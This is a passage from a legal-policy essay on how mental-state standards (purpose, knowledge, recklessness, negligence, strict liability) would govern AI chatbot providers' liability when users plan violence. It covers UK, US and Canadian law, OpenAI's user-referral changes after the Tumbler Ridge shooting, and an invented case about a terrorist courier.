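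Hall also considered a developer who learns that people are misusing a model and does nothing. English law can punish someone who creates a danger and then fails to deal with it, such as a man who drops a lit cigarette and leaves the fire to spread. He found no case applying this rule to a tool for producing text, and thought it "highly doubtful" that AI developers have such a duty.

Some British offenses require only recklessness, but they do not cover what a chatbot provider does. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) notes that a person can be guilty of encouraging terrorism if they publish a statement and are at least aware of the risk that it will encourage someone. In his earlier report, Hall concluded that a model's developer is unlikely to count as the publisher of what the model writes, and that no statement is published when a chatbot talks privately to one user. He called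 such conversations "entirely unrestricted by terrorism legislation", unless the user is preparing an attack or obtains instructions for one.

Hall suggested a new offense, modelled on the law against hacking tools, of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred over race, religion or sexuality. He rejected a broader offense of intending a model to produce terrorist content. English law can treat a person who is virtually certain of a result as intending it, so that offense could have covered the makers of every popular chatbot.

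The government accepted in the Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025) that applying terrorism law to AI developers poses "practical challenges", and agreed to consider the problem in its plans for AI legislation. In March 2026 it proposed a power for ministers to amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the use of AI services for serious crimes, including terrorism. Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, warned in *Round 2* (2026) that the power was broad enough to create new criminal offenses. Parliament could accept or reject each set of changes but not amend it, so ministers could end up choosing the mental state required for AI companies to be liable, with little debate.

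### AI laws that name a mental state

Texas requires intent. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm someone or commit a crime. Victims cannot sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix, with daily penalties if a violation continues.

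The act will rarely matter to the provider of a general-purpose chatbot, because such a provider does not aim to encourage violence and has a defense if "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. The ban also covers only incitement and encouragement, and a chatbot that only tells a gunman when a building is busiest has not clearly done either. The act would apply to an extremist who builds a chatbot to persuade lonely teenagers to carry out attacks, though he too would get 60 days' notice.

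An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Senate Bill 3444), would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause", provided it published a safety protocol and a report on each new model. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system acting largely on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

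This would have produced a strange result. If a careless developer's model helped someone make a nerve agent, the victims' families could have sued for negligence if it killed 20 people, but would have had to prove recklessness if it killed 200. Careful design matters most for disasters on that larger scale, though a defender of the bill could reply that only the largest disasters threaten to bankrupt a developer, and that the public would get safety reports in exchange.

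OpenAI supported the bill, which critics called unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that senators extended the bill's deadline several times before sending it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. In July Illinois enacted a different law that requires developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Capitol News Illinois.

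Canada came closest to a recklessness offense for AI providers. A 2022 bill included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, under which a company would have committed a crime if, without lawful excuse, it made an AI system available while knowing that its use was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless as to whether it was, and the use then caused such harm. The maximum fine would have been C$25 million or 5 percent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, a year before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

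Newer US proposals mostly concern who should pay. In the autumn of 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, partly out of concern about cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Often nobody intends such an attack, so a law that required intent would not cover much of what worries the senators. Florida's attorney general has proposed penalties for chatbot crimes that include heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

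### Dogs, Pintos and a self-driving car

US courts already apply recklessness in some cases about violence. Posner accepted it for donors to Hamas in *Boim*, and the Supreme Court accepted it for threats in *Counterman*. Prosecutors have also used recklessness, or something close to it, against people who made or kept dangerous things. Marjorie Knoller was convicted after dogs she kept killed her neighbour, but a jury acquitted Ford, and prosecutors declined to charge Uber over its self-driving car in Tempe.

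Knoller had unusually specific warnings. Just Security reports that people told her the dogs had killed livestock, and that neighbours and professionals advised her to muzzle and train them. The dogs had already bitten a neighbour and lunged at a pregnant woman. Knoller admitted she was not strong enough to control them, but still walked them unmuzzled through the building. A muzzle would have been cheap, and nobody benefited from leaving it off.

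Ford's executives allegedly knew of a flaw in a car that many people found useful, but not which drivers it would harm. The trial was also narrower than the case's reputation suggests. Indiana had only just extended its reckless homicide law to failures to act, so the jury had to concentrate on the 41 days between that change and the crash. Ford had already announced a recall before that period began, so the jurors judged how quickly the company had responded to the danger more than whether it should have built the car that way.

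In Tempe, Uber had put a backup driver in the car to take over if the software failed. A streaming device distracted her, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

These cases are limited evidence, because juries don't explain acquittals and a decision not to prosecute binds nobody. Still, Just Security sensibly reads them to mean that a maker is most at risk of liability when it could predict a specific harm and ignored warnings about it. An AI company would resemble Knoller if its reviewers repeatedly reported a user for planning to kill his former wife and managers took no action. It would be more like Ford if it knew that its model sometimes explained how to make explosives and was slow to fix the problem.

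### Is it reckless to run a chatbot?

The obvious objection to a recklessness standard is that every large provider would count as reckless. A company with 500 million users is practically certain to serve some would-be attackers, and staying in business anyway would be reckless if recklessness meant only ignoring a known risk.

Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustified. A surgeon who performs an operation that kills one patient in three takes a very large risk, but she is not reckless if the patients would otherwise die. A car manufacturer knows that some buyers will drive drunk and that a few may drive into crowds. People accept this because cars are useful and the manufacturer cannot tell which buyers are dangerous. In a 2020 case about bail conditions, the Supreme Court of Canada listed the factors for judging recklessness: the extent of the risk, the nature of the harm,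 the social value of taking the risk and how easily the person could have avoided it. Under that approach, running a general-purpose chatbot with reasonable safeguards is not reckless.

This is a good reply, but it justifies the service as a whole, not every decision the company makes in running it. Suppose the company could add a filter for questions about explosives that would prevent one killing a year. If the filter would cost $2 million a year and wrongly refuse one request in 100,000, leaving it out would be hard to justify. If it would wrongly refuse one request in 20, including many from farmers, miners and chemistry students, leaving it out might be quite reasonable. Chatbots bring much the same benefits to hundreds of millions of people in both cases, so whether the omission is justified depends on how much danger it adds and on the expense and wrongful refusals the filter would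 bring.

The *Model Penal Code*'s requirement of a gross departure further protects companies in states that follow the code. A company would usually be safe if its safeguards were about as good as its competitors'. It would face a serious risk of liability if its own engineers had warned that people could die and it still removed a filter that all its competitors use.

The company also cannot be sure that a jury will agree with its judgment. Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by specifying which safeguards are enough, as Illinois partly tried to do with its published protocols.

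The balance is very different for a single account, because the chatbot's value to everyone else does not justify keeping one dangerous customer, and closing an account costs the company perhaps $20 a month. If a reviewer thinks there is an 8 percent chance that a user is about to attack a school, doing nothing would be very hard to justify. The case for calling the police about every such user is weaker, because about eleven of every twelve would be harmless, and some would be frightened teenagers. A second reviewer could read the conversation in a few minutes, so a company that skipped even that would have the weakest excuse.

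## How does the risk of liability change what companies do?

Companies that are liable only for what they know have a reason not to look for misuse. Liability for carelessness gives them a reason to look, but also to refuse too many requests and report too many people. Laws on similar subjects have made companies overcautious even when those laws required knowledge or intent. No study has isolated the effect of any mental-state standard on an AI provider, so the evidence comes from social networks, classified-ads sites and banks.

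### Why a company might not look

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten users a year carry out attacks that a company's chatbot helped them plan. Having people review flagged conversations would cost $20 million a year and stop eight of the attacks. The reviewers would misjudge the other two users, and a jury would find that one reviewer had actually known what was coming. Damages would be $50 million per attack.

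| | No review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $20 million |
| Damages if the law requires knowledge | $0 | $50 million |
| Damages if carelessness is enough | $400 million | $50 million |
| Total if the law requires knowledge | $0 | $70 million |
| Total if carelessness is enough | $400 million | $70 million |

If the law requires knowledge for liability, the company saves $70 million by reviewing nothing, and eight more attacks happen. If carelessness is enough, the company owes damages for the eight attacks that review would have stopped, so reviewing saves it $330 million.

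The example exaggerates how much companies gain from ignorance. A company that reviews nothing will still face harsh press coverage after an attack, and willful blindness counts as knowledge, though only when someone at the company already strongly suspects a particular user.

US courts once unintentionally gave online services a reason not to review what they carried. In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it did not review the newsletter and had no reason to know what was in it. In 1995 a New York judge treated a rival service, Prodigy, as the publisher of its users' posts, largely because Prodigy screened them for offensive content. Congress passed section 230 the following year, partly to reverse the Prodigy ruling. If section 230 does not cover a chatbot's answers, as seems likely, AI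 companies that monitor conversations could increase their own liability in any lawsuit that depends on what they knew.

### Why a company might report too many people

Now suppose that carelessness is enough to make a company liable, and its staff are unsure about one account. If they do nothing and the user attacks, the company pays $50 million. If they report a harmless user to the police, the company loses only about $500 in staff time, because few such users will sue and fewer will win. The user might lose $50,000 from a search of the home, a lost job or a night in a cell. Assume that a report always prevents the attack.

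The company saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking is above 1 in 100,000. But if the harm to users counts too, a report is worthwhile only when the chance is above about 1 in 1,000. The company would therefore report many people between those two levels, even though those reports do more harm than good. Refusing to answer a question costs the company even less than reporting someone, so it would also refuse to answer many novelists and history students.

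A negligence standard would not cause over-reporting if courts applied it perfectly, because it is reasonable not to report a user who has a 1-in-10,000 chance of committing an attack. But jurors will judge the company's decision knowing that the attack happened, so its safest policy is to report more users than the law requires. Strict liability would cause over-reporting even if juries never made mistakes, since the company would pay for every attack but not for the harm to the people it wrongly reported.

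### What fear of section 2339B did to social media

No court has decided whether a social network provides material support by letting a designated terrorist group keep an account, and the US government has given no public sign that it plans to prosecute a network for this. But the Stanford law professor Douek argues in *The Long Online Shadow of the Material Support Law* that fear of the law has led platforms to remove far more than it forbids.

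In 2020, for example, Zoom cancelled several events with Leila Khaled, an activist associated with a designated Palestinian group. Its representatives later said they did not know whether hosting her would count as a "service". They thought Zoom would be liable only under a narrow legal theory, but cancelled anyway because of the risk.

Most companies cite their own rules instead of the law, so much of Douek's evidence is indirect. The video site Rumble and President Trump's Truth Social both present themselves as alternatives to platforms that censor, yet both ban content from terrorist organizations. Rumble's terms refer to the US and Canadian governments' designations of such organizations, and Truth Social tells its users that the law requires the ban. Both companies tolerate so much other content that dislike of violent material doesn't explain the bans well, so Douek is probably right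 that they believe the law requires them.

The removals have caught a lot of legitimate material:

- A YouTube program for finding terrorist propaganda deleted hundreds of thousands of videos that documented human rights abuses in places such as Syria.
- In 2021 Facebook removed references to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, because it had confused the name with that of a terrorist group.
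- Many platforms ban independent praise of listed groups, which the Supreme Court said in *Holder* that the statute does not cover.

Meta also commissioned an independent review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine. The reviewers found no intentional bias, but found unintentional bias that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. They attributed it partly to how Meta interpreted its duties under the material support law.

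Douek accepts that platforms have other reasons to remove this material, including advertisers and political pressure, and that outsiders can see little of how they decide. The evidence is mostly examples, so it cannot show how much of the material would have stayed online under a different law.

Social media platforms looked for accounts tied to listed groups, although the calculation above would predict that they avoid looking, because section 2339B requires knowledge. They probably looked because posts are public. Once a journalist or senator points to a Hamas account, the platform can no longer say that it didn't know. Chatbot conversations are private, so an AI company can stay ignorant much more easily and is more likely than a social network to respond to a knowledge standard by not looking. It might still refuse whole topics connected with listed groups, since it can do that without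 learning anything about a user.

### Classified ads and charities' bank accounts

In 2018 Congress passed a law on online sex trafficking, usually called FOSTA. It removed section 230 protection against some claims and made it a crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Within days of the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its whole US personals section, including ordinary dating ads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision.

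In 2020 Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf published a survey of sex workers for Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' collective. Almost three-quarters of the 98 people who answered online said FOSTA had made their income less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The survey is weak evidence of FOSTA's effects because the respondents were volunteers, there was no comparison group, and the government seized Backpage within a week of the president signing the law.

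Craigslist closed its personals section in response to FOSTA, even though the law's basic offense requires intent, which Craigslist presumably lacked. A demanding mental-state requirement does not reassure a company much if the rest of the law is vague, the penalty is severe and the service earns little.

Banks have treated charities in a similar way. A 2017 survey of 305 US charities that work abroad, published by the Charity & Security Network, which represents American nonprofits, found that about two-thirds had trouble with their banks, most often delayed transfers. Fewer than one in ten had lost an account, but about 40 percent said they had sometimes carried cash instead, which is much harder to trace than a bank transfer. The survey relied on what the charities reported, and it can't show how much of the trouble came from banks' fear of liability and how much from small charities being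 unprofitable customers. Douek also cites aid organizations that blame fear of the material support law for a "dramatic, negative effect" on their work in conflict zones.

An AI company could easily make the same decision. Suppose a medical charity in Gaza wants 30 accounts at $20 a month. Hiring a lawyer for one hour to check its local partners could cost more than the $600 the charity would pay each month.

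### What OpenAI changed after Tumbler Ridge

Before OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users, its stated practice was that reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the new criteria in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026, sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting (O'Leary, 2026). The company wrote that it could now report a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria. Mental-health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

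OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company reviews conversations. Programs flag conversations, trained staff assess them in context, and a small number go to a deeper investigation that can lead to a call to the police. The post gives no figures for how many people do this work.

On October 30 OpenAI published its first count of referrals to law enforcement, "over 200" between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. The number could reflect a much lower threshold for referral or hardly any change. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

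Police and other government agencies are also asking OpenAI for more data. OpenAI reported 224 requests for data other than content in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 for the first half of 2026. Between the same two periods, requests for content rose from 75 to 146 and emergency requests from 10 to 28.

The letter about the new criteria came before the lawsuits, so the lawsuits do not seem to have prompted the changes. According to Carrier Management (2026), Canadian ministers had just told OpenAI that they would legislate if it did not improve its safety protocols quickly. O'Leary also wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", which may have been before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer.

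The date when OpenAI loosened its criteria could matter in court. Federal rules of evidence stop plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, because companies would otherwise be afraid to make them. The rule does not cover improvements made before the injury. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February 2026, the families could show the jury the new criteria and ask why nobody had gone back to Van Rootselaar's conversations. OpenAI's chief executive later told the minister that the company was reassessing past cases, The Logic reported.

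Changes made later in the year, while dozens of suits were pending, are more likely to reflect the risk of liability. But by then OpenAI also faced a criminal investigation in Florida, new legislative bills and much bad publicity, and nobody outside the company can separate the effects of these pressures.

### What the caution costs users

The October post links to a news report about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer as an example of a referral that worked. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Rijo writes that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

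His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the referral has a serious flaw, because the replies could show whether he was playing out a story or whether the model had encouraged him. They could also be evidence against OpenAI.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the 200 referrals were mistaken. About 184 would concern harmless people if the referrals were as accurate as a single human review in the earlier example, and about 22 would if they were as accurate as two independent reviews.

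OpenAI will also have ChatGPT give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, even when the information is available elsewhere online. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), these limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so they also cover criminologists, journalists and school safety officers. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens repeatedly.

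This rule is easy for OpenAI to apply because it does not need to work out who is asking. It may also be sensible, if past attackers do serve as models for new ones. But a researcher who loses access has no easy remedy. Similarly, Douek notes that users generally cannot sue a platform for removing their posts.

Harm to privacy is harder to measure. People tell chatbots about anger and fantasies that they would not mention to a friend, and some will stop if they expect a police visit. That would hurt them and could make the public less safe, because a chatbot can't calm down someone who no longer talks to it. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Canadian privacy advocate Sharon Polsky asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

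### Laws that would require reports

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies that store users' information to promptly tell the authorities if they become aware of anything that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Whether this covers chatbot conversations is unsettled. If it does, it combines both of the bad incentives above, because companies have nothing to report if they never look at conversations and must report mere suspicions if they do.

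Canada's main proposal, Bill C-34, takes a softer approach. The version published at first reading would require a chatbot to break off the conversation if a user says he intends to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct him to a crisis service staffed by people. The company would have to disclose its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, the number of notifications and the staff it assigns to safety, but the chatbot provisions would not require it to call the police. According to the law firm Osler's summary, *Bill C-34 at a glance*, companies would also have no general duty to search for harmful content.

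People have criticised the bill from both sides. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). An article in The Epoch Times makes the opposite complaint, that unclear duties and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue will push companies to over-comply. A House of Commons committee was still holding hearings in early December (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026).

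The disclosure rules are the most useful part of the bill. They would supply the figures missing from OpenAI's October post, and a company could not make its figures seem better by not looking for cases, since having reported zero would be embarrassing after an attack.

A California bill would require companion chatbots to pause after a user makes two credible "crisis expressions" within 72 hours, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The California Assembly says these expressions include statements of intent to harm other people. The chatbot would stay paused until a human moderator had read the conversation and chosen a response under the company's own policy.

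Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, proposes a narrow duty to warn that would begin only after a program flags a user and a person reviews the flag. This would spare the police thousands of unreviewed flags. On its own, though, the rule would give companies a reason to skip the review, since they could then avoid the duty to warn. It would work much better alongside a duty like California's to have someone read the most serious conversations.

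Under the US duty to report child sexual abuse material, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. Many are probably reliable, because software can match images against known ones. A similarly broad mandate to report violent conversations could leave the police with a huge number of reports that they couldn't quickly check.

### The case for more liability

In the invented example, a law that required knowledge for liability would save the company $70 million and leave the families of people killed in eight preventable attacks with $400 million in losses. A company has less reason to spend money on better safeguards if it does not pay for the harm they would have prevented. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that OpenAI's promises after Tumbler Ridge cannot replace enforceable duties, because the company can drop a voluntary policy at any time.

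There is little direct evidence that liability makes AI companies spend more on safety, but bars offer a fairly close comparison. In many US states, a bar that serves an obviously drunk customer can be liable to the people he injures on his way home. In 2011, Rammohan and colleagues reviewed studies of these laws and found that alcohol-related road deaths fell by a median of about 6 percent. So making a business pay for what its customers do to strangers can save lives. AI companies have a harder job than bars, though, because a bartender can see that a customer is drunk without reading his private messages, and wrongly refusing someone a drink does less harm than wrongly reporting him to the police.

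Lawmakers could keep much of this benefit and reduce the overcaution by making companies liable for careless review but not for honest mistakes in careful review. For example, a law could require a trained person to read the most serious flags within a day and write down a reason for each decision. A company that did this would not be liable even if the reviewer was wrong. It would have a strong reason to look at the conversation about the synagogue and much less reason to report the novelist.

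## How would each standard decide the same case?

Suppose a member of the Islamic State uses an American company's chat service to translate messages and plan trips, and the group then attacks a hotel. Under current US law, the company could be guilty of a crime if someone there had worked out who he was and kept serving him. The victims' families would probably still lose a suit under JASTA, because that help is only loosely connected to the attack. Changing the required mental state matters mainly when the company suspected the user or avoided finding out who he was.

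### The courier

In this invented case, the user is a courier for the Islamic State. He pays $20 a month to a company that runs its own model, and over four months he uses it to translate messages and plan trips. None of the messages mentions an attack, and the model answers him as it would anyone else. On two of the trips he meets the men who later attack a hotel in Lisbon and kill nine people, two of them American.

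There are five versions of what the company had before the attack:

- *General awareness.* Executives know that terrorist groups use chatbots, including theirs, but nobody there has heard of the courier.
- *Unread flag.* After two months a safety filter flags his account, and nobody opens the flag. About one such flag in 1,000 is right.
- *Reviewer's conclusion.* After two months a reviewer reads his conversations and concludes, correctly, that he belongs to the Islamic State. The account stays open.
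- *Stopping one review.* A reviewer tells her manager that the courier very probably belongs to the group and asks for a day to confirm it. The manager tells her to drop the matter and leaves the account open.
- *Stopping all reviews.* To save money, the company closes its review team before anyone has looked at the courier's account.

In the table, the purpose column shows whether anyone at the company wanted the attack to succeed. The next three columns cover the courier's link to the group, and the last column shows whether the company failed to take reasonable care.

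| What the company had | Purpose | Knowledge | Willful blindness | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General awareness | No | No | No | No | Only if its safeguards were poor |
| Unread flag | No | No | No | Probably not | Arguable |
| Reviewer's conclusion | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping one review | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping all reviews | No | No | Probably not | Arguable | Probably |

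Nobody at the company wanted the attack, so a purpose standard excuses the company in every row. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) describes a 1967 California case about a man named Lauria, whose telephone answering service took calls for prostitutes. He admitted that he knew what some of his customers did and tolerated them "as long as they paid their bills". The court held that his knowing help was not criminal because he had no intent to further the crime and no stake in it. The manager who stopped the review could make much the same defense.

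The reviewer's conclusion counts as the company's knowledge because she reached it while doing her job. The manager is willfully blind because he believed the courier very probably belonged to the group and took a deliberate step to avoid confirming it. The executives who closed the whole review team had no belief about the courier.

Recklessness is hardest to judge when the company stops all reviews. The executives knew that some flagged users were dangerous and that nobody would look at them. A court would have to decide whether ignoring a risk from users in general is enough for recklessness, and whether saving the reviewers' salaries justified ending the reviews. That justification is much stronger for a start-up with six employees than for a company with 100 million users.

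The unread flag could support a negligence claim, depending on why nobody read it. If reviewers opened the most serious flags each day and the courier's flag ranked 90,000th, leaving it unread was probably reasonable.

### Prison and damages

These mental states lead to different results depending on who brings the case.

| What the company had | Prosecution under 2339B | JASTA suit | Negligence suit |
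|---|---|---|---|
| General awareness | Not guilty | Fails | Fails unless safeguards were poor |
| Unread flag | Not guilty | Fails | Weak |
| Reviewer's conclusion | Guilty | Probably fails | Stronger, but duty and causation are in dispute |
| Stopping one review | Guilty | Uncertain | Same |
| Stopping all reviews | Probably not guilty | Fails | Carelessness is easy to show, causation hard |

Under section 2339B, prosecutors would not need to connect the service to the Lisbon attack, except to seek a life sentence. Only service provided after the reviewer's conclusion counts, so the first two months are not a crime. The manager who left the account open could go to prison, but the reviewer, who reported the courier and had no power to close his account, is a much less likely defendant.

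Section 2339A would not apply in any of the five versions, because nobody at the company knew that the courier's work was for a violent crime.

Only the two American families could sue under JASTA. Even in the reviewer's case, knowing who the courier was would not be enough under *Taamneh*, and the reviewer would not have learned from routine messages that the company was making terrorism more likely. The families' chances improve if the company normally closed such accounts and the manager made an exception, since the Second Circuit has suggested that making such exceptions can be evidence of intent.

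All nine families could sue for negligence, although the company would probably argue that the foreign families' cases belong in Portugal. They would have to persuade a court that the company owed them a duty, and then prove causation. Closing the account would probably have saved nobody, because the courier could have planned the same trips on a travel website. Calling the police might have saved people, but the families normally have to show that it probably would have. If the evidence suggests only a 30% chance that the police would have stopped the attack, the families lose even if the company was plainly careless.

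The contents of the messages can matter more than the legal standard. Suppose one message made it plain that the second trip was for an attack, and the reviewer understood this before the model planned the trip. If the company let the model go ahead, prosecutors could add a charge under 2339A. The American families would have a good JASTA claim if the law requires only knowledge but would lose if it requires purpose. The choice between those two standards matters most in this version of the case.

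If the courier had only translated football reports, the company could still be guilty under 2339B, but the families' claim would fail under any mental state standard, because the translations did not contribute to the attack.

### Proposals to protect more companies

R Street Institute's *Amicus Brief in Supreme Court Case Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the think tank filed before the Court ruled, proposed that a platform should be liable for aiding only if it actually knew that a specific piece of user content substantially assisted a terrorist act. Its best argument relies on *Smith v. California*, a 1959 case about a bookseller. A bookseller who is liable for books he has not read will stock only the few he has read, so customers lose access to lawful books too. A platform that risks damages because it knows some of its users are terrorists has a similar reason to remove too much content.

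The main objection to R Street Institute's proposal is that a company could know exactly who a user is and do nothing. In the courier's case, the company would escape civil liability in all five versions, because no single translation visibly helped an attack. The proposal also fits chatbots poorly, because R Street designed it for companies that carry other people's speech.

Hoover, in *The Case for Reforming JASTA*, a 2023 law review note, suggests that Congress consider requiring purpose while letting any amount of help count. Hoover is mainly concerned about aid work. In 2019, victims of nearly 200 attacks in Afghanistan sued seventeen development contractors, demining groups and other organizations from which the Taliban had extorted money. The court dismissed the case, but the threat of such suits can keep organizations out of places that need them. A Treasury licence to operate there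 protects against sanctions but not JASTA suits, so Hoover also wants the government to be able to grant licences that block these suits.

The licences are a good idea and would solve much of the problem without changing the mental state required for liability. A purpose requirement would go much further and protect the manager who stopped the review of the courier's account. It is also less necessary now, because *Taamneh*, decided after Hoover wrote, made suits over ordinary services much harder to win.

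### Proposals to weigh help against knowledge

Mentzer would make the required mental state depend on how much the company helped. Knowledge would be enough if the help was very substantial. If the help was modest, the company would be liable only if it wanted the attack to happen. In cases between these, victims would have to prove that the company intended to facilitate the attack.

Mentzer applies the scale to the telecommunications company that supplies Iran's Revolutionary Guard. If the company had made hundreds of special devices and trained the Guard's leaders to use them, it would be enough that it knew an attack would follow. If it had sold standard devices only once, the victims would need evidence like a recording of executives welcoming attacks that would drive competitors away.

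The best argument for this scale is that it fits the older cases. It also has a precedent in a 1953 draft of the *Model Penal Code*, under which knowledge was enough to make someone liable for substantially facilitating a crime.

Mentzer concedes that the scale is somewhat vague but thinks this is tolerable in civil cases. A bigger problem is that JASTA requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly" however much help it gave. Chatbots would also be hard to place on the scale, because the company offers everyone the same product but the model writes a new answer for each user. If a court treated the courier's account as ordinary service, the families would have to prove purpose and would lose in all five versions.

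Parr assembles the strongest realistic claim against a social network. In it, a terrorist group earns advertising money from the platform, and the victims can show how much. The network leaves the group's account up for a long time while removing similar ones. The attacker becomes radicalized through the account, and the group then directs the attack. Parr still expects the claim to fail, because the victims could show at most that the network was reckless.

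Two of these factors, long service and uneven enforcement, could also help the courier's victims. The revenue factor is much less relevant, since chatbot companies normally charge users rather than pay them. But stored conversations might provide the evidence of knowledge that Parr's imagined victims lack.

Parr also shows how size protects a company. Linda Hamilton was liable after keeping the books for one burglar. An accounting firm that falsified tax returns for millions of customers would be harder to sue over any one burglary, even though it would help far more burglars.

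### Proposals to reach more companies

A rule of liability after notice would make a company responsible once it learned that a user was dangerous. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, comes close to this rule with a duty to protect or warn that begins once a person has reviewed a flag. Lawmakers and courts could build on existing law, since 29 US states already impose such a duty on therapists and another 17 permit therapists to disclose threats. Lior adds that disclosure is easier to justify for AI companies, which owe users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients.

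The company that ignored its reviewer's conclusion would have breached this duty. Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness as an excuse, so stopping that one review would not protect the company. Stopping all reviews might protect it, which is the strongest objection to the proposal. Another objection is that a reviewer often can't tell whom a user threatens, so it is unclear to whom the company owes the duty. That matters less for a member of the Islamic State, because the police would want to hear about him even if he had named no target.

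Congress could easily enact a recklessness standard by adding "or recklessly" after "knowingly" in JASTA, as it did to securities law in 2010. Parr recounts that even before then, some courts had accepted severe recklessness as enough to hold people liable for aiding a fraud, at least if they owed the victims a duty. Parr thinks JASTA excludes recklessness because such a duty is lacking, not because of the wording. The wording seems a better explanation, since Congress used both words in 2010 but only "knowingly" in JASTA six years later.

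A recklessness standard would make little difference to the courier's case as described. It would matter more if the reviewer had only suspected him and the manager had left the account open without further checks, though the families would still have to prove substantial help. The strongest objection to this standard is that companies would drop charities and journalists who looked slightly suspicious.

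In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts stop asking about mental states when a program causes the harm. Courts would instead either presume that the program intends the foreseeable results of what it does, or require the people who design and run it to take reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states mainly to protect their freedom, so that fear of making an honest mistake doesn't silence a speaker, and that a program has no such freedom to protect. They also argue that a company should not owe less care because it has replaced an employee with software.

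The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* makes the opposite argument about chilled speech. An AI developer cannot check every answer the way a newspaper can check every sentence before printing it, so a developer that fears liability may block whole subjects. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests do not normally excuse a speaker, and that a person who knowingly defames a politician is liable even if readers wanted the story. That reply does not fully answer the objection, because the people affected by the blocking would mostly be asking for lawful information.

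Their proposed safe harbor is a better answer. Writing about copyright, they suggest protecting a company that takes reasonable steps, such as installing and updating filters, even if some infringing answers get through. A similar rule for violence would let the company in the courier's case defend itself by showing that it had carefully reviewed its most serious flags. The proposal makes most sense in suits for damages. If courts applied it to 2339B, engineers could go to prison for carelessness, which few people would defend.

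Two proposals from 2026 would instead treat the software's conduct as a kind of mental state. Sheppard suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has been told of a highly foreseeable crime and still gives answers that clearly help. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) offers factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. It would attribute that conduct to people or companies without making the system a legal person.

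This standard is attractive because a company could no longer escape liability on the grounds that no employee saw the conversation. But every message passes through the model, so a company could be guilty over a conversation its staff had no realistic chance of reading. Sheppard recognizes this problem and leaves open whom the state would punish, and how.

### Strict liability and the largest disasters

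The case for strict liability is strongest for extreme harms. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes Lior as saying that for highly dangerous activities the state of mind "typically" does not matter. Under strict liability, a company that profits from an activity that could kill thousands would have to pay even if it had been careful, and the victims would not need its internal messages to prove their case.

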